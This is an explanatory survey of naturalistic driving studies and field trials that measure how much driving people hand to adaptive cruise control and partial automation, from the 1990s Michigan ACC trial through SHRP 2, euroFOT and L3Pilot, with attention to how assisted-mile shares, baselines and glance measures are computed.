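# Naturalistic driving studies of how much driving people hand to driver-assistance systems

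## What it means to measure how much driving is handed over

Driver-assistance systems do part of the driving, such as keeping a steady gap to the car ahead or holding the middle of the lane, while a person stays responsible for the car. Sales figures are a poor measure of how much people use these systems, because an owner may never switch them on. Since the 1990s, researchers have therefore put cameras and data loggers in ordinary people's cars to record when drivers engage the systems, where they look while using them, and how control returns to the driver. People now also hand work to software agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human input, and measuring that delegation raises many of the same problems.

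The main result of a driving study is usually a percentage of miles. Its meaning depends on what the system was doing during those miles and which miles the researchers used as the denominator.

### What the car does and what the driver still does

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) controls speed and keeps a set gap to the car ahead, but does not steer. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in its lane. A car that does both at once has partial automation, or Level 2.

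SAE International, an engineering association, defines the level numbers in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the "dynamic driving task". This includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users, but not choosing a destination or deciding when to travel. A feature's level depends on how much of this task it performs, who must step in when it cannot continue, and whether it works only under certain conditions. The examples below are from PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page chart for the public.

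| Level | The system, while engaged | The person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | ACC alone |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road, responds and supervises at all times | ACC with lane centering |
| 3 | Does all the driving, under limited conditions | Stays ready to take over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
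| 4 | Does all the driving under limited conditions, and handles its own failures | Need not take over | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | As Level 4, in all conditions | Need not take over | None yet on the chart |

Conventional cruise control counts as Level 0 because it holds a speed without responding to traffic. Lane keeping assistance that only nudges a drifting car back is also Level 0. The level describes the feature engaged at a given moment, not the car, so a single trip can pass through Levels 0, 1 and 2 several times. A researcher who knows only the model of a car knows the highest level it can reach, but not the level at which its owner drove. The standard has no intermediate levels, and one of its drafters told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that "Level 2-Plus" does not exist.

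At Level 2, the driver does whatever part of the driving the system doesn't, supervises the system, decides when to switch it on and off, and immediately takes over all of the driving whenever the situation requires. Supervising includes intervening as well as watching. In SAE's example, a driver brakes after noticing that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance in a curve.

At Level 3 the system also monitors the road. *Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor", while at Level 3 the person need only be available to take over on request. SAE compares this to a telephone, which people notice ringing without having monitored it. A Level 3 system must also keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks for help, whereas a Level 2 driver must be ready immediately.

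SAE reserves the term "request to intervene" for that Level 3 alert. In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a Virginia Tech study for NHTSA, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) also applied it to Level 2, because they reasoned that the driver is the one who must step in there too. Their wider sense covers any alert telling the driver to put hands on the wheel or take control, and it suits research on Level 2 cars better.

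### Ways of watching people drive

A naturalistic driving study records people's everyday driving for weeks or years, with no experimenter in the car and no assigned tasks. Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, describe the aim as recording natural behaviour while disturbing it as little as possible. Researchers often fit their equipment to the participant's own car. Cameras film the driver and the road, while a logger reads speed, pedal use and system state from the CAN bus, the car's internal data network.

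In a simulator, the researcher controls nearly everything. For *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, 29 people sat in a Jaguar cab inside a projection dome at the University of Leeds and drove a motorway with a continuous stream of slow traffic in the inside lane and none in the outside lane. In a simulator like this, researchers can put every driver through the same event, including events too dangerous to stage on a road. But the results are a poor guide to how often the same people would switch a system on during their own commute.

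*Simulator vs. On-Road Evaluation*, a comparison by the National Advanced Driving Simulator, which has an obvious stake in the result, cites a study that recorded one crash per 36,600 km of naturalistic driving and one near-crash per 4,000 km. The rarity of these events seriously limits research on crashes, but it matters much less for measuring how much drivers use assistance systems, because every kilometre provides data on use.

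On-road experiments use real cars in real traffic, but the researcher controls the design. Participants in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* came to a laboratory, were fitted with equipment to record their hearts' electrical activity, and went out to the partially automated car assigned to them for the day. In many such experiments, an observer rides along. Carsten, Kircher and Jamson (2013), in *Vehicle-based studies of driving in the real world*, reviewed the evidence on whether an observer changes how people drive and found it limited and conflicting. One study measured average speeds about 2 km/h lower with an experimenter aboard, and others found no change.

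A field operational test is a large road trial of a named system, usually with a planned comparison. Typically, participants drive wherever they like, with the system switched off for some weeks and then made available. The comparison lets researchers attribute a change in behaviour to the system with some confidence. A purely naturalistic study has no planned comparison, and Carsten and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, it cannot support causal claims. This limitation matters for assisted driving because drivers choose when to use the system. Those whom Russell and colleagues recorded were less likely to engage assistance in rain or heavy traffic, so their assisted miles were easier on the whole, and comparing them directly with their manual miles would make the system look better than it is.

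The term "naturalistic" is also used loosely. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* describes its design as hybrid naturalistic: 30 people drove for six to eight weeks with no set route, but were told to use the automation as often as they felt comfortable. This instruction is a sensible way to collect a lot of assisted driving for analysis, but it makes the study a bad measure of how much assistance people choose, because some of the use came from following the instruction.

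Surveys are cheap, reach thousands of people, and are the natural way to find out about drivers' trust or motives, but they are weaker measures of behaviour. In *How Reliable Are Drivers' Statements About Their Engagement in Non-Driving-Related Tasks?*, Petzoldt, Eisele and Feinauer (2025) compared survey answers with video of the same people from SHRP 2, a large American naturalistic study. They annotated 120 six-second clips of each of 144 drivers for phone use, eating, smoking and similar activities. Of the 36 drivers who had said they never did such things, only nine abstained in every clip. Across the whole sample, the correlation between reported and observed frequency was 0.40, which is good enough to rank groups but poor for judging any one driver. Part of the mismatch comes from the survey question, which lumped many activities together and asked about the previous twelve months.

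Questions about assistance systems have a further weakness because many owners do not know which systems their car has. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars listed in an equipment catalogue as having both ACC and lane keeping assistance as standard. They found that 17.1% wrongly believed their car lacked ACC and 29.4% that it lacked lane keeping assistance. Drivers who do not know their car has ACC can hardly report how many miles they drove with it on. People also misjudge how well they understand these systems. In a survey of 3,466 drivers by Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, buyers of new cars rated their understanding higher than buyers of used cars did, but a direct test of knowledge found no such difference.

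### The share and its denominators

The usual measure of use is the share of assisted miles, meaning the miles driven with partial automation engaged, divided by a stated total of miles:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{miles with partial automation engaged}}{\text{total miles counted}}$$

Suppose a driver covers 20 city miles at 20 mph and 80 highway miles at 60 mph, with partial automation engaged for 40 of the highway miles. The city driving takes 60 minutes, and the highway driving takes 80 minutes, 40 of them with automation engaged.

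| Divided by | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All miles | 40 / 100 miles | 40% |
| Highway miles | 40 / 80 miles | 50% |
| All driving time | 40 / 140 minutes | 29% |

All three figures are correct. The time figure comes out lowest because people tend to use assistance where traffic moves fast, and fast miles take less time. In general

$$\text{share of time} = \text{share of miles} \times \frac{\text{average speed overall}}{\text{average speed while assisted}}$$

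In this example, the driver averages about 43 mph overall and 60 mph while assisted, so 40% of miles is only 29% of driving time. Time is the better measure of how long a person spends supervising a machine, while miles are better for comparisons with crash statistics, which commonly use distance.

Highway miles are a rough stand-in for eligible miles, those driven where and when the driver could have engaged the system. If ten of the 80 highway miles had no usable lane markings, the eligible total would drop to 70 and the share would rise to 57%, even though the driver did nothing differently. The share of eligible miles comes closest to measuring the driver's choice, because it excludes miles where the system was unavailable. It is also the hardest to compute, because someone has to determine mile by mile whether the system would have worked.

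In Russell and colleagues' study, the share of driving handed over depends on which miles are counted. The 120 participants drove 216,585 miles, 70,384 of them (32%) with steering and speed control both engaged. The share rises to 43% if the total includes only the 163,226 miles driven at 40 mph and above, which the researchers used as an estimate of where the systems were available. The 40 mph threshold was a compromise across five car models. The Tesla Model S would steer from 20 mph and the Infiniti Q50 only from 45, so a single threshold excludes some miles on which the Tesla could have helped and includes some on which the Infiniti could not. Checking lane markings over the whole data set was not feasible.

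The numerator can also vary. The same drivers covered another 50,454 miles with only one of the two features active. Counting those miles as assisted brings the share to 56% of all miles, or 74% of miles at 40 mph and above. The assisted share for one fleet can therefore range from about a third to about three quarters, depending on definitions that might not appear in a press release.

### Averaging over drivers

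Researchers studying more than one driver must also choose whether to pool the miles or average the drivers' individual shares. If one person drives 1,000 miles with 60% of them assisted, and another drives 200 miles with none assisted, pooling the miles gives 600 out of 1,200, or 50%. Averaging the two drivers' shares, 60% and 0%, gives 30%.

If driver $i$ covers $m_i$ miles, $a_i$ of them assisted, then for $n$ drivers

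$$\text{pooled share} = \frac{\sum a_i}{\sum m_i} \qquad\qquad \text{mean of drivers} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{a_i}{m_i}$$

The pooled share is an average of the drivers' shares, weighted by how far each one drives. It exceeds the unweighted mean when the people who drive most also use assistance for more of their driving, which is plausible for long highway commutes. The pooled share measures how much of a fleet's traffic runs under assistance. The unweighted mean is better for questions about people, such as how much a typical owner relies on the system, though it gives a person who drove ten miles the same weight as one who drove a thousand. A study that publishes the spread of individual shares is more useful than one that gives either average alone, because an average can be far from every driver's share, as 30% is in the example.

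The same choice arises when researchers pick video to examine. Russell and colleagues drew up to twelve 15-second windows of recording (epochs) per driver from assisted driving, and similar numbers from driving with one feature or neither engaged. They did not adjust for how much each person used the systems, because they wanted to draw conclusions about drivers and could not predict use in advance. Heavy users therefore do not dominate the sample, but the proportion of assisted epochs reflects the sampling plan and does not measure how much driving was assisted.

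### What a share leaves out

The share of miles driven with assistance, even when carefully computed, overstates what the driver has given up if "handed over" is taken literally. A person who uses partial automation for every mile of a trip hands over steering and speed control throughout but remains responsible for watching the road. Whether the person actually watches is a separate matter. SAE International assigns roles by the system's design, not the driver's conduct, so a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". If two people each cover 40% of their miles with assistance, one attentive and the other reading messages, the logger will record 40% for both.

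Researchers therefore also measure glances, disengagements and takeover time. A glance is a period in which the driver's eyes rest on one region, such as the road or the instrument cluster. Long or frequent glances away from the road suggest that supervision has lapsed. A disengagement is any change from partial automation to a lower level of assistance or to manual driving, whether the driver or the system starts it. Takeover time is the time from a request to intervene, or from the disengagement, until the driver resumes control. Russell and colleagues measured how long drivers took after a request to react visibly, which might mean only looking at the instrument panel, and how long they took to put a hand back on the wheel.

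Brief disengagements barely change the share of miles driven with assistance. If the driver in the worked example took back control ten times for ten seconds each at 60 mph, the assisted distance would fall by less than two miles and the share from 40% to 38%. Yet those ten disengagements may be the best evidence in the recording that the driver was paying attention, or that the system kept getting into difficulty.

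Researchers also have to interpret drivers' glances. Russell and colleagues coded glances at the mirrors and side windows as on-road and glances at the instrument panel as off-road. But the panel shows whether assistance is on and whether the car can detect the lane markings, and the team took drivers' attention to it as a sign of supervision.

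## Cruise-control trials and the first camera studies in the United States, 1996 to 2014

Between July 1996 and September 1997, the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute lent ten cars with prototype adaptive cruise control (ACC) to 108 people, who drove them in place of their own. NHTSA's *Intelligent Cruise Control Field Operational Test* (1998) gives an early measurement of how much driving people delegate when they can choose. The drivers steered throughout, so the system would now be classed as Level 1 automation.

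### The Michigan cruise-control trial

An infrared sensor in the grille measured the distance to the car ahead and how fast the gap was closing. The system held the gap by easing the throttle or shifting down a gear. It could not brake and did not respond to stopped objects, so the driver had to handle any situation that needed more than mild slowing.

In the first week, participants could drive manually or with conventional cruise control. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) then replaced conventional cruise control; 84 drivers had it for one week and the other 24 for four weeks. The researchers drew 6,000 names at random from licence records in eight Michigan counties, removed people with bad driving records, and sent the rest postcards that did not mention the subject of the study. From the 443 who called, they chose a sample balanced by age, sex and cruise-control habits. Everyone watched an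 18-minute video and tried ACC on a highway with a researcher aboard. The trial therefore measured use by people who knew their car had ACC and how to use it, which is not true of many owners today.

The participants drove 114,044 miles, 30.7% of them with ACC and 9.5% with conventional cruise control. These shares are hard to compare because most participants had each system for only part of the trial. They also include city miles driven at speeds where neither system would work. According to the mileage tables in the NHTSA report, participants used ACC for about 36% of the miles they drove between 35 and 85 mph, the range in which the researchers considered it usable. Without the first week, when nobody could switch ACC on, the figure is 53%, which is close to a share of eligible miles. The equivalent figure for conventional cruise control is 35%.

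| Miles counted | Conventional cruise control | ACC |
|---|---|---|
| All miles in the trial | 9.5% | 30.7% |
| 35 to 85 mph, while the system was available | 35% | 53% |
| Interstate highways | 40% | 62% |
| Other roads | 9% | 20% |
| Commuting trips | 25% | 37% |

Drivers used ACC for only 17.5% of their driving time, but for about 77% of the miles they drove above 65 mph. They also used it less in the heavier traffic of commuting hours, and about a fifth less on the way home than on the way to work.

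Between 55 and 85 mph, the median driver used adaptive cruise control (ACC) for 77% of miles, but individual shares ranged from 8% to 98%. People in their sixties used it most. The researchers attributed this to driving style because younger drivers tended to follow more closely and drive faster than the surrounding traffic, which ACC made harder. Among those who had the car for two weeks, people who already used cruise control had ACC on for 77% of their miles in that speed range, compared with 63% for those who rarely or never used cruise control.

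Participants' opinions of ACC were a much worse guide to how much they used it. They rated their comfort with the system on a seven-point scale, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between these ratings and use. Most ratings were high, which left little variation to analyze, but some people who gave low ratings used ACC a good deal.

Among the five-week drivers, ACC use between 35 and 85 mph fell only from 56% in the first week with the system to 54% in the fourth, which is decent evidence that short-lived enthusiasm did not inflate all these figures. But the researchers admitted only frequent cruise-control users to the five-week group, and four weeks is too short to show how use changes over the life of a car.

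The trial also provided an early record of how drivers end assistance. They braked to end about 80% of the 7,256 ACC engagements. They had learned to wait while the system responded to a closing gap, and when they did brake to resolve a conflict with a car ahead, they slowed about twice as hard as when leaving conventional cruise control. NHTSA suggested that some drivers might be watching the road less and relying on the feel of the car slowing to alert them. The trial could not settle this because it did not record where drivers were looking. Its video came from a forward-facing camera, as *Evaluation of the Intelligent Cruise Control System* (Koziol, Inman and colleagues, 1999) describes.

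Koziol and colleagues, who evaluated the trial independently for NHTSA, associated ACC with safer driving than manual control and, to a lesser extent, than conventional cruise control. *Safety Benefits Estimation of an Intelligent Cruise Control System* (1999) used the trial's data to simulate two kinds of rear-end crash on freeways and estimated that ACC would be about 17% effective at preventing them. Both results depend on comparing miles when drivers chose to use ACC with miles when they did not. No one crashed in the 35,000 miles driven with ACC on, but that is far too little driving to show much about crash risk.

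### A year in a hundred cars

The next large American study filmed drivers but did not test an assistance system. In *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study*, Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006) wanted to see what happens in the seconds before a crash, which police reports reconstruct from the memories of shaken and sometimes evasive people. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted 100 cars in the Washington area with cameras covering five views, radar and motion sensors. Participants owned 78 of the cars, and the other 22 were leased for the study. Each car stayed in the study for 12 to 13 months. The 241 drivers, including family and friends who borrowed the cars, covered about two million miles in nearly 43,000 hours.

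To record more crashes, the researchers recruited many drivers who were under 25 or drove long distances. They recorded 82 crashes, most of them minor, of which 15 were reported to the police. That is one police-reported crash per 133,000 miles even in a fairly risky group, so a clean record over 35,000 miles in Michigan is to be expected with or without ACC.

The Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) repeated this kind of study on a much larger scale from 2010 to 2013. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports that it involved 3,358 vehicles at six sites around the country. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* gives totals of more than 3,500 drivers aged 16 to 98, about 35 million miles and more than a million hours of video.

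### From hard braking to a coded event

Nobody could watch that much video closely, so the researchers searched the sensor data for signs of trouble. They called these signs triggers. SHRP 2 used a dozen trigger algorithms, including these:

| Trigger | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Hard braking | Deceleration of at least 0.65 g, even for a single reading |
| Braking on a freeway | Deceleration of at least 0.3 g |
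| Sideways force | At least 0.75 g to either side for 0.2 seconds |
| Swerve | Rotation accelerates sharply one way, then the other, within two seconds |

One g is the acceleration due to gravity, and a car braking at 0.65 g loses about 14 mph every second. The freeway threshold is lower because drivers there seldom need to brake even moderately. Researchers also found events in other ways, such as a button participants could press after a close call.

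When a signal crossed its threshold in the 100-Car study, software copied the video and sensor readings from 60 seconds before that moment to 30 seconds after it. An annotator then watched the clip to see what had happened. This step was essential because ordinary driving often produces the same sensor readings as a narrow escape. Dingus and colleagues tried to define a near-crash by measurements alone and concluded that it was not yet feasible. A trained person could sort real conflicts from false alarms at about 50 clips an hour.

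In SHRP 2, a crash meant any contact that measurably transferred energy, or running off the road unintentionally. A near-crash was an event in which the participant or someone else had to manoeuvre rapidly to avoid a crash. Planned manoeuvres did not count, however abrupt. If the annotator judged the evasive manoeuvre necessary but not urgent, the clip went into a milder category and received no further analysis.

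For each crash or near-crash that passed, annotators coded 75 variables, including the weather, the position of the driver's hands, and any secondary task such as using a phone. For many variables, they started coding five seconds before the event that triggered the conflict, such as the car ahead braking. New annotators had to score 90% on a test against expert coding, and a second person reviewed every crash and near-crash. The work was slow, and more than 100 people took part.

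The totals still depend on how researchers search for events, and near-crash counts depend partly on the thresholds they use. Hankey and colleagues report 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* gives more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes, with a slightly lower mileage. More driving cannot explain the difference, so it must come from how researchers looked for events or classified them.

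### Why crashes need a baseline

In the 100-Car data, inattention, including drowsiness, contributed to 78% of crashes and 65% of near-crashes. These percentages do not measure the risk of inattention, because they leave out how often people drove inattentively without incident. Dingus and colleagues acknowledged this gap for phones and other distractions and left it to later work.

Hankey and colleagues illustrate the problem with mirror checks. Drivers check their mirrors constantly, so mirror checks will turn up before many crashes even if they cause none. To correct for this, researchers draw random clips of ordinary driving, called baselines, and code them in the same way. They can then compare how common a behaviour is in the two sets, usually with an odds ratio:

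$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{events with the behaviour} / \text{events without it}}{\text{baselines with the behaviour} / \text{baselines without it}}$$

Suppose drivers are holding a phone in 60 of 300 near-crashes and in 1,000 of 10,000 baseline clips. The odds of holding a phone are 60 to 240 in the near-crashes and 1,000 to 9,000 in the baselines, so the odds ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.111, or 2.25. If drivers check a mirror in a fifth of the clips in both sets, the ratio is 1, and mirror checks show no association with near-crashes. A ratio above 1 does not prove that holding a phone causes near-crashes, since people may hold phones more often in heavy traffic, which has its own risks.

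For comparison with crashes, the SHRP 2 team drew clips of ordinary driving at random, in proportion to each participant's driving time above 5 mph, with at least one clip per person. The team decided against matching each crash with clips from similar conditions, such as the same weather and time of day, because matched clips cannot show how common a behaviour is in driving generally. The random sampling produced 20,000 baseline clips balanced across drivers and another 12,586 for researchers who needed a larger sample and could accept a less balanced one.

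### What the event studies left out

None of the 75 coded variables records whether cruise control or any other assistance was on, so the random baselines do not measure delegation. If the team had coded ACC use, the fraction of baselines with ACC on would have estimated the share of moving time under assistance, because the team sampled by driving time. The 100-Car fleet could not have contributed much anyway, as it consisted of ordinary models such as the Toyota Corolla and Ford Taurus, generally from 1995 to 2003.

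The 32,586 baselines also covered less than 0.03% of the video, about 270 hours even if each lasted 30 seconds. Annotators opened about 6.5 million SHRP 2 trip files, nearly all of them, but only to check who was driving and whether that person had consented.

Researchers left most of the rest of the ordinary driving unexamined. A driver sets off no trigger by reading a message for eight seconds on an empty road, or by supervising an assistance system badly for an hour without incident. The method suited its purpose of explaining crashes, and the raw recordings remained available for other questions. Researchers could not study uneventful driving closely on a large scale until software could label video continuously.

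The main American field operational test of these years studied warning systems. In the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems trial (IVBSS) of 2009 and 2010, the University of Michigan lent Honda Accords to 108 drivers for about six weeks each. The warnings were silent for the first 12 days, after which the cars alerted drivers to dangers such as an impending rear-end crash or a drift out of the lane. A parallel trial used heavy trucks. Warnings leave all the driving to the person, so IVBSS could measure how people respond to alerts but not how much driving they hand over. Researchers in the euroFOT project were studying that question in Europe with ACC.

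### Whether people drive differently on camera

All of these studies rely on the assumption that drivers soon forget the equipment. The best evidence for this from this generation of studies is in the 100-Car data, and it is limited. Dingus and colleagues compared the number of crashes, near-crashes and lesser incidents in the first hours of driving with the number later. Drivers appeared to be more careful in the first hour, but the effect then faded. Six people drove their own car first and a leased one later, and none of them had an event in the first hour in either car.

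Six drivers are very few, and events are rare enough that an hour without one can easily be chance. The comparison also shows only whether behaviour changed over time, so it would miss a driver whom the cameras made slightly more careful all year. The recordings do contain severe drowsiness, aggressive driving and traffic violations, so the cameras did not make everyone drive well. Drivers may still do these things more often when no one is filming, and counting events does not measure whether they glance at their phones less on camera.

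Car ownership may have mattered more. Drivers of leased cars had more events throughout the year than people driving their own cars, and the gap remained when the researchers compared drivers of similar age. The six drivers who switched from their own cars to leased ones had 9 events in their first ten hours in their own cars and 18 in their first ten hours in the leased ones. The year-long difference was probably not statistically significant, and the switchers always drove the leased car second, so the order may have affected their results. Still, Dingus and colleagues suspected that people take more risks in a car they do not have to insure or repair. If so, this may also have affected driving in the Michigan ACC trial, where every car was on loan.

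## European field tests from euroFOT to L3Pilot and Hi-Drive, 2008 to 2025

In 2008 a European project called FESTA spent eight months compiling a handbook for field operational tests. The euroFOT project, which began the same year, applied the handbook's method to about a thousand cars and trucks, roughly a hundred times as many as in the Michigan cruise-control trial. Later projects revised the handbook, and FOT-Net and CARTRE's *FESTA Handbook* (2018) is the seventh version. The eighth and last came out in 2021, according to *The FESTA Methodology*, a page on the Connected Automated Driving website. European projects now use a successor, the Common Evaluation Methodology.

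### From a question to a signal

Under the FESTA method, researchers decide what to ask before they decide what to record. In *D3 Common vision regarding vehicle systems FOTs* (2010), the FESTA Consortium tells them to choose the functions they will test, define the situations in which drivers would use them, and write research questions about those situations. They turn each question into a hypothesis that data could contradict, and link it to a performance indicator, which is the number they will use to test it. Then they work out which sensor signals they need to calculate that number. For adaptive cruise control (ACC) in euroFOT, one such chain ran roughly as follows:

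| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Function | ACC together with forward collision warning |
| Situation | Following another car on a motorway |
| Research question | Does the function make driving safer? |
| Hypothesis | Drivers keep a longer time gap to the car ahead |
| Performance indicator | Average time headway |
| Signals | Distance to the car ahead, own speed |

Time headway is the time a car would take to cover the gap in front of it:

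$$\text{time headway} = \frac{\text{distance to the car ahead}}{\text{own speed}}$$

At 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, a gap of 45 metres is a headway of 1.5 seconds.

Researchers usually draw the method as a V, which Capello, Fresta and colleagues explain in *Exploiting Big Data for Experiment Reporting* (2023). The left side runs down from functions and questions to sensors, the test drives are at the bottom, and the right side runs back up through data processing and analysis to effects on society.

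In practice, researchers also fit their questions to the data they can collect. *Managing Big Data for Addressing Research Questions in a Collaborative Project* (Bellotti, Osman and colleagues, 2020) describes how the L3Pilot team first wrote a wide range of questions based on the literature, then revised or ranked them after checking whether the test sites could supply the data.

### Baseline, treatment and scaling up

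The typical euroFOT test lasted twelve months. Researchers kept the systems switched off for the first three months, the baseline period, and recorded ordinary driving. Drivers could then use the systems whenever they liked during the treatment period.

This split was a compromise. In the project's *Final Report*, Kessler, Etemad and colleagues (2012) describe simulations in which periods of equal length, with about 120 drivers at each site, worked best. Adding drivers also helped more than adding months, because a half-year study of 120 people could detect an effect that a full-year study of 60 would miss. But many participants had just bought their cars and paid for the systems, and the team thought it unreasonable to withhold the systems for long.

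Every driver also started with the baseline period, although the planners would ideally have varied the order. For people who had just bought a car, the baseline was therefore their first three months in it, which fell in a different season from most of the treatment period.

The last step is to extend the results from the test fleet to a whole country or continent. To estimate safety effects, the euroFOT team identified the crashes that a system might prevent, measured changes in warning signs such as harsh braking, and applied those changes to accident statistics for the 27 countries then in the European Union. This method works only if the warning signs predict real crashes well.

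### What a thousand vehicles provided

EuroFOT ran from May 2008 to June 2012, with centres in France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. The systems tested included adaptive cruise control (ACC), conventional cruise control, a speed limiter, navigation, a fuel-efficiency adviser, and warnings about collisions, lane departures, blind spots and sharp curves. Only the two kinds of cruise control continuously took over part of the driving.

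Kessler and colleagues report 980 vehicles and a total distance of 32 million km in one place and 35 million in another. Volvo trucks covered more than 14 million km, and Fiat drivers covered another 8 million, for which the researchers collected only questionnaires. The statistical analysis of ACC uses only 1.35 million km, about 4% of the larger total, driven by 174 car drivers and 53 truck drivers. Motorways account for 95% of that distance, so the evidence for rural and urban roads is much weaker.

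The most useful figure on delegation comes from 100 customers' cars in Germany, whose drivers had adaptive cruise control (ACC) active for 49.4% of their motorway kilometres. *Behavioral Changes and User Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, by Benmimoun, Zlocki and Eckstein, reports that dealers recruited people who had bought a car with ACC and forward collision warning. The researchers installed data loggers but no cameras, to avoid modifying the cars or influencing the drivers, and gave no instructions about when to use the systems.

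Michigan drivers had used ACC for 62% of their interstate miles. They drove borrowed cars and had a lesson in using the system, whereas the Germans had chosen and paid for it. Traffic, speeds and the systems themselves also differed, so the two trials cannot show why the German share was lower.

In Germany, travel time with ACC active rose by 31% between the first and last months of the test, and the frequency of activations rose by 53%. These are relative increases, so a driver who began with ACC on 30% of the time would end at about 39%. The drivers reported no such change in their questionnaires, and their trust ratings stayed level. Use in Michigan had hardly changed over four weeks, so habits may take months to form, in which case a short trial could understate how much driving people eventually hand over. Seasonal changes in traffic may explain part of the German increase.

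### Safer driving or easier roads

EuroFOT's results for cars compare driving with ACC active against the baseline period:

| Change with ACC active | Motorway | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time headways under 0.5 seconds | −73% | −81% | −63% |
| Harsh braking | −67% | −45% | −32% |
| Average speed | +2% | +4.5% | +2% |

On motorways, average headway grew by about 16% and fuel consumption fell by 2.77%. The effects on trucks were smaller, with a 5% longer headway, 37% less harsh braking and 1.78% less fuel.

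The change in headway is plausible because much of it is mechanical. ACC offers a fixed set of gaps, none shorter than the legal minimum, which people driving manually do not always respect. The fall in harsh braking is harder to interpret because drivers chose when to switch ACC on. During the treatment period, cars averaged 84 km/h with ACC active and 57 km/h without it on rural roads, and 116 and 101 km/h on motorways. Yet average motorway speed over the whole treatment period, with and without ACC, was slightly lower than in the baseline. Drivers were therefore switching ACC on where traffic was already moving well, rather than driving faster overall because of it, and harsh braking is probably rarer in such traffic anyway.

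Benmimoun and colleagues compared driving in similar situations, accounting for factors such as weather, road type and traffic. This helps, but drivers also react to things that a logger does not record. Comparing all baseline driving with all treatment driving would avoid the problem, because it would include the difficult stretches that drivers chose to drive without the system. The headline safety figures exclude those stretches from the treatment data.

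The drop in incidents also depended on how they were counted. Incidents on motorways fell by more than 80% when software searched for unusual vehicle movements, but by just over 30% when people judged the events on video, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant.

The share of driving handed over enters directly into the scaled-up estimates. For fuel, Benmimoun and colleagues multiplied the saving with ACC active by the share of motorway kilometres on which drivers used it:

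$$2.77\% \times 49.4\% \approx 1.37\%$$

Across all motorway driving by cars in the European Union, this comes to almost 700 million litres a year. The calculation assumes that everyone would use ACC as much as people who chose to buy it, which is probably too generous. Kessler and colleagues also estimated that ACC and collision warning in every car could affect 2.2% to 5.7% of injury accidents on motorways. They stress that this estimate rests on many assumptions. The German fleet had fewer than four accidents, far too few to test the estimate.

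### Where drivers looked while ACC was on

Car drivers handed over some of the work of watching the road along with speed control. In euroFOT, they were three times as likely to do something else that needed their eyes, such as reading a map or looking at a passenger, when using ACC and collision warning. The difference disappeared during incidents, and truck drivers showed no increase.

*The timecourse of driver visual attention in naturalistic driving*, a 2015 paper from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, examined why safety measures improved while drivers did more secondary tasks. It compared drivers' glances in several kinds of motorway driving, including stretches where ACC braked hard and others where it maintained speed.

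*Drivers anticipate lead-vehicle conflicts during automated longitudinal control* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2016) reports that, in critical events from the euroFOT recordings, drivers tended to look back at the road in anticipation of a conflict, before the collision warning sounded. Three cues drew their eyes back: their own car slowing, the brake lights ahead, and looming, which is the growth of the car ahead in the driver's view. Slowing seemed to matter most. When drivers had not anticipated the threat, the warning was effective at redirecting their attention.

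NHTSA had suspected something similar after the Michigan trial. The finding is much more reassuring about conflicts that ACC detects than about obstacles it misses, because the driver's strongest cue is the system's own braking, and the car does not slow down for an obstacle the system misses. In a thesis on the same subject, Morando reported that drivers generally paid less attention to the road ahead with ACC than when driving manually, though their glances still followed the traffic situation closely.

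Between December 2014 and September 2015, a later Swedish project recorded driving in ten Volvo V60s fitted with eye trackers. The cars had ACC and a lane keeping aid, which together do not count as partial automation. Drivers used the systems as they wished.

Morando, Victor and Dozza (2020), in *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour in manual and automated*, naturalistic driving, studied stretches in which drivers repeatedly looked away and back, as people do when typing an address. An algorithm marked a sequence when it contained at least three glances away from the road, separated by looks at the road of no more than three seconds. The researchers then estimated typical values for each kind of driving, along with their uncertainty:

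| Within a sequence | Manual | ACC and lane keeping aid |
|---|---|---|
| Median glance away from the road | 0.83 s | 0.85 s |
| Share of time looking at the road | 49% | 48% |
| Median length of the sequence | 7.4 s | 7.6 s |

The sequences were nearly identical with and without assistance. In both conditions, drivers looked at the road about half the time, compared with about 80% in routine driving overall.

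This does not contradict the euroFOT result, because the model describes what happens within a sequence, not how often sequences occur. Drivers may start secondary tasks more often with ACC on and still divide their attention in the usual way once they have started. The model draws on only 16 drivers, two of whom appeared in both conditions, and covers daylight driving above 60 km/h with no vehicle within 50 metres ahead. There was too little data to model heavier traffic, where looking away is more dangerous.

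### L3Pilot and the people at the wheel

From 2017 to 2021, the Volkswagen-led L3Pilot project tested prototypes that could do all of the driving under limited conditions. *Joint European effort boosts automated driving* (2021), a statement from ika, the automotive institute at RWTH Aachen University, gives the final totals. The project equipped 70 vehicles from 13 brands and tested them in seven countries. Most functions were Level 3 systems for motorways, traffic jams and city streets, while Level 4 functions handled only parking and close-distance manoeuvres. The cars covered more than 400,000 km on motorways, about half automated and half manual for comparison, and another 24,000 automated km in cities.

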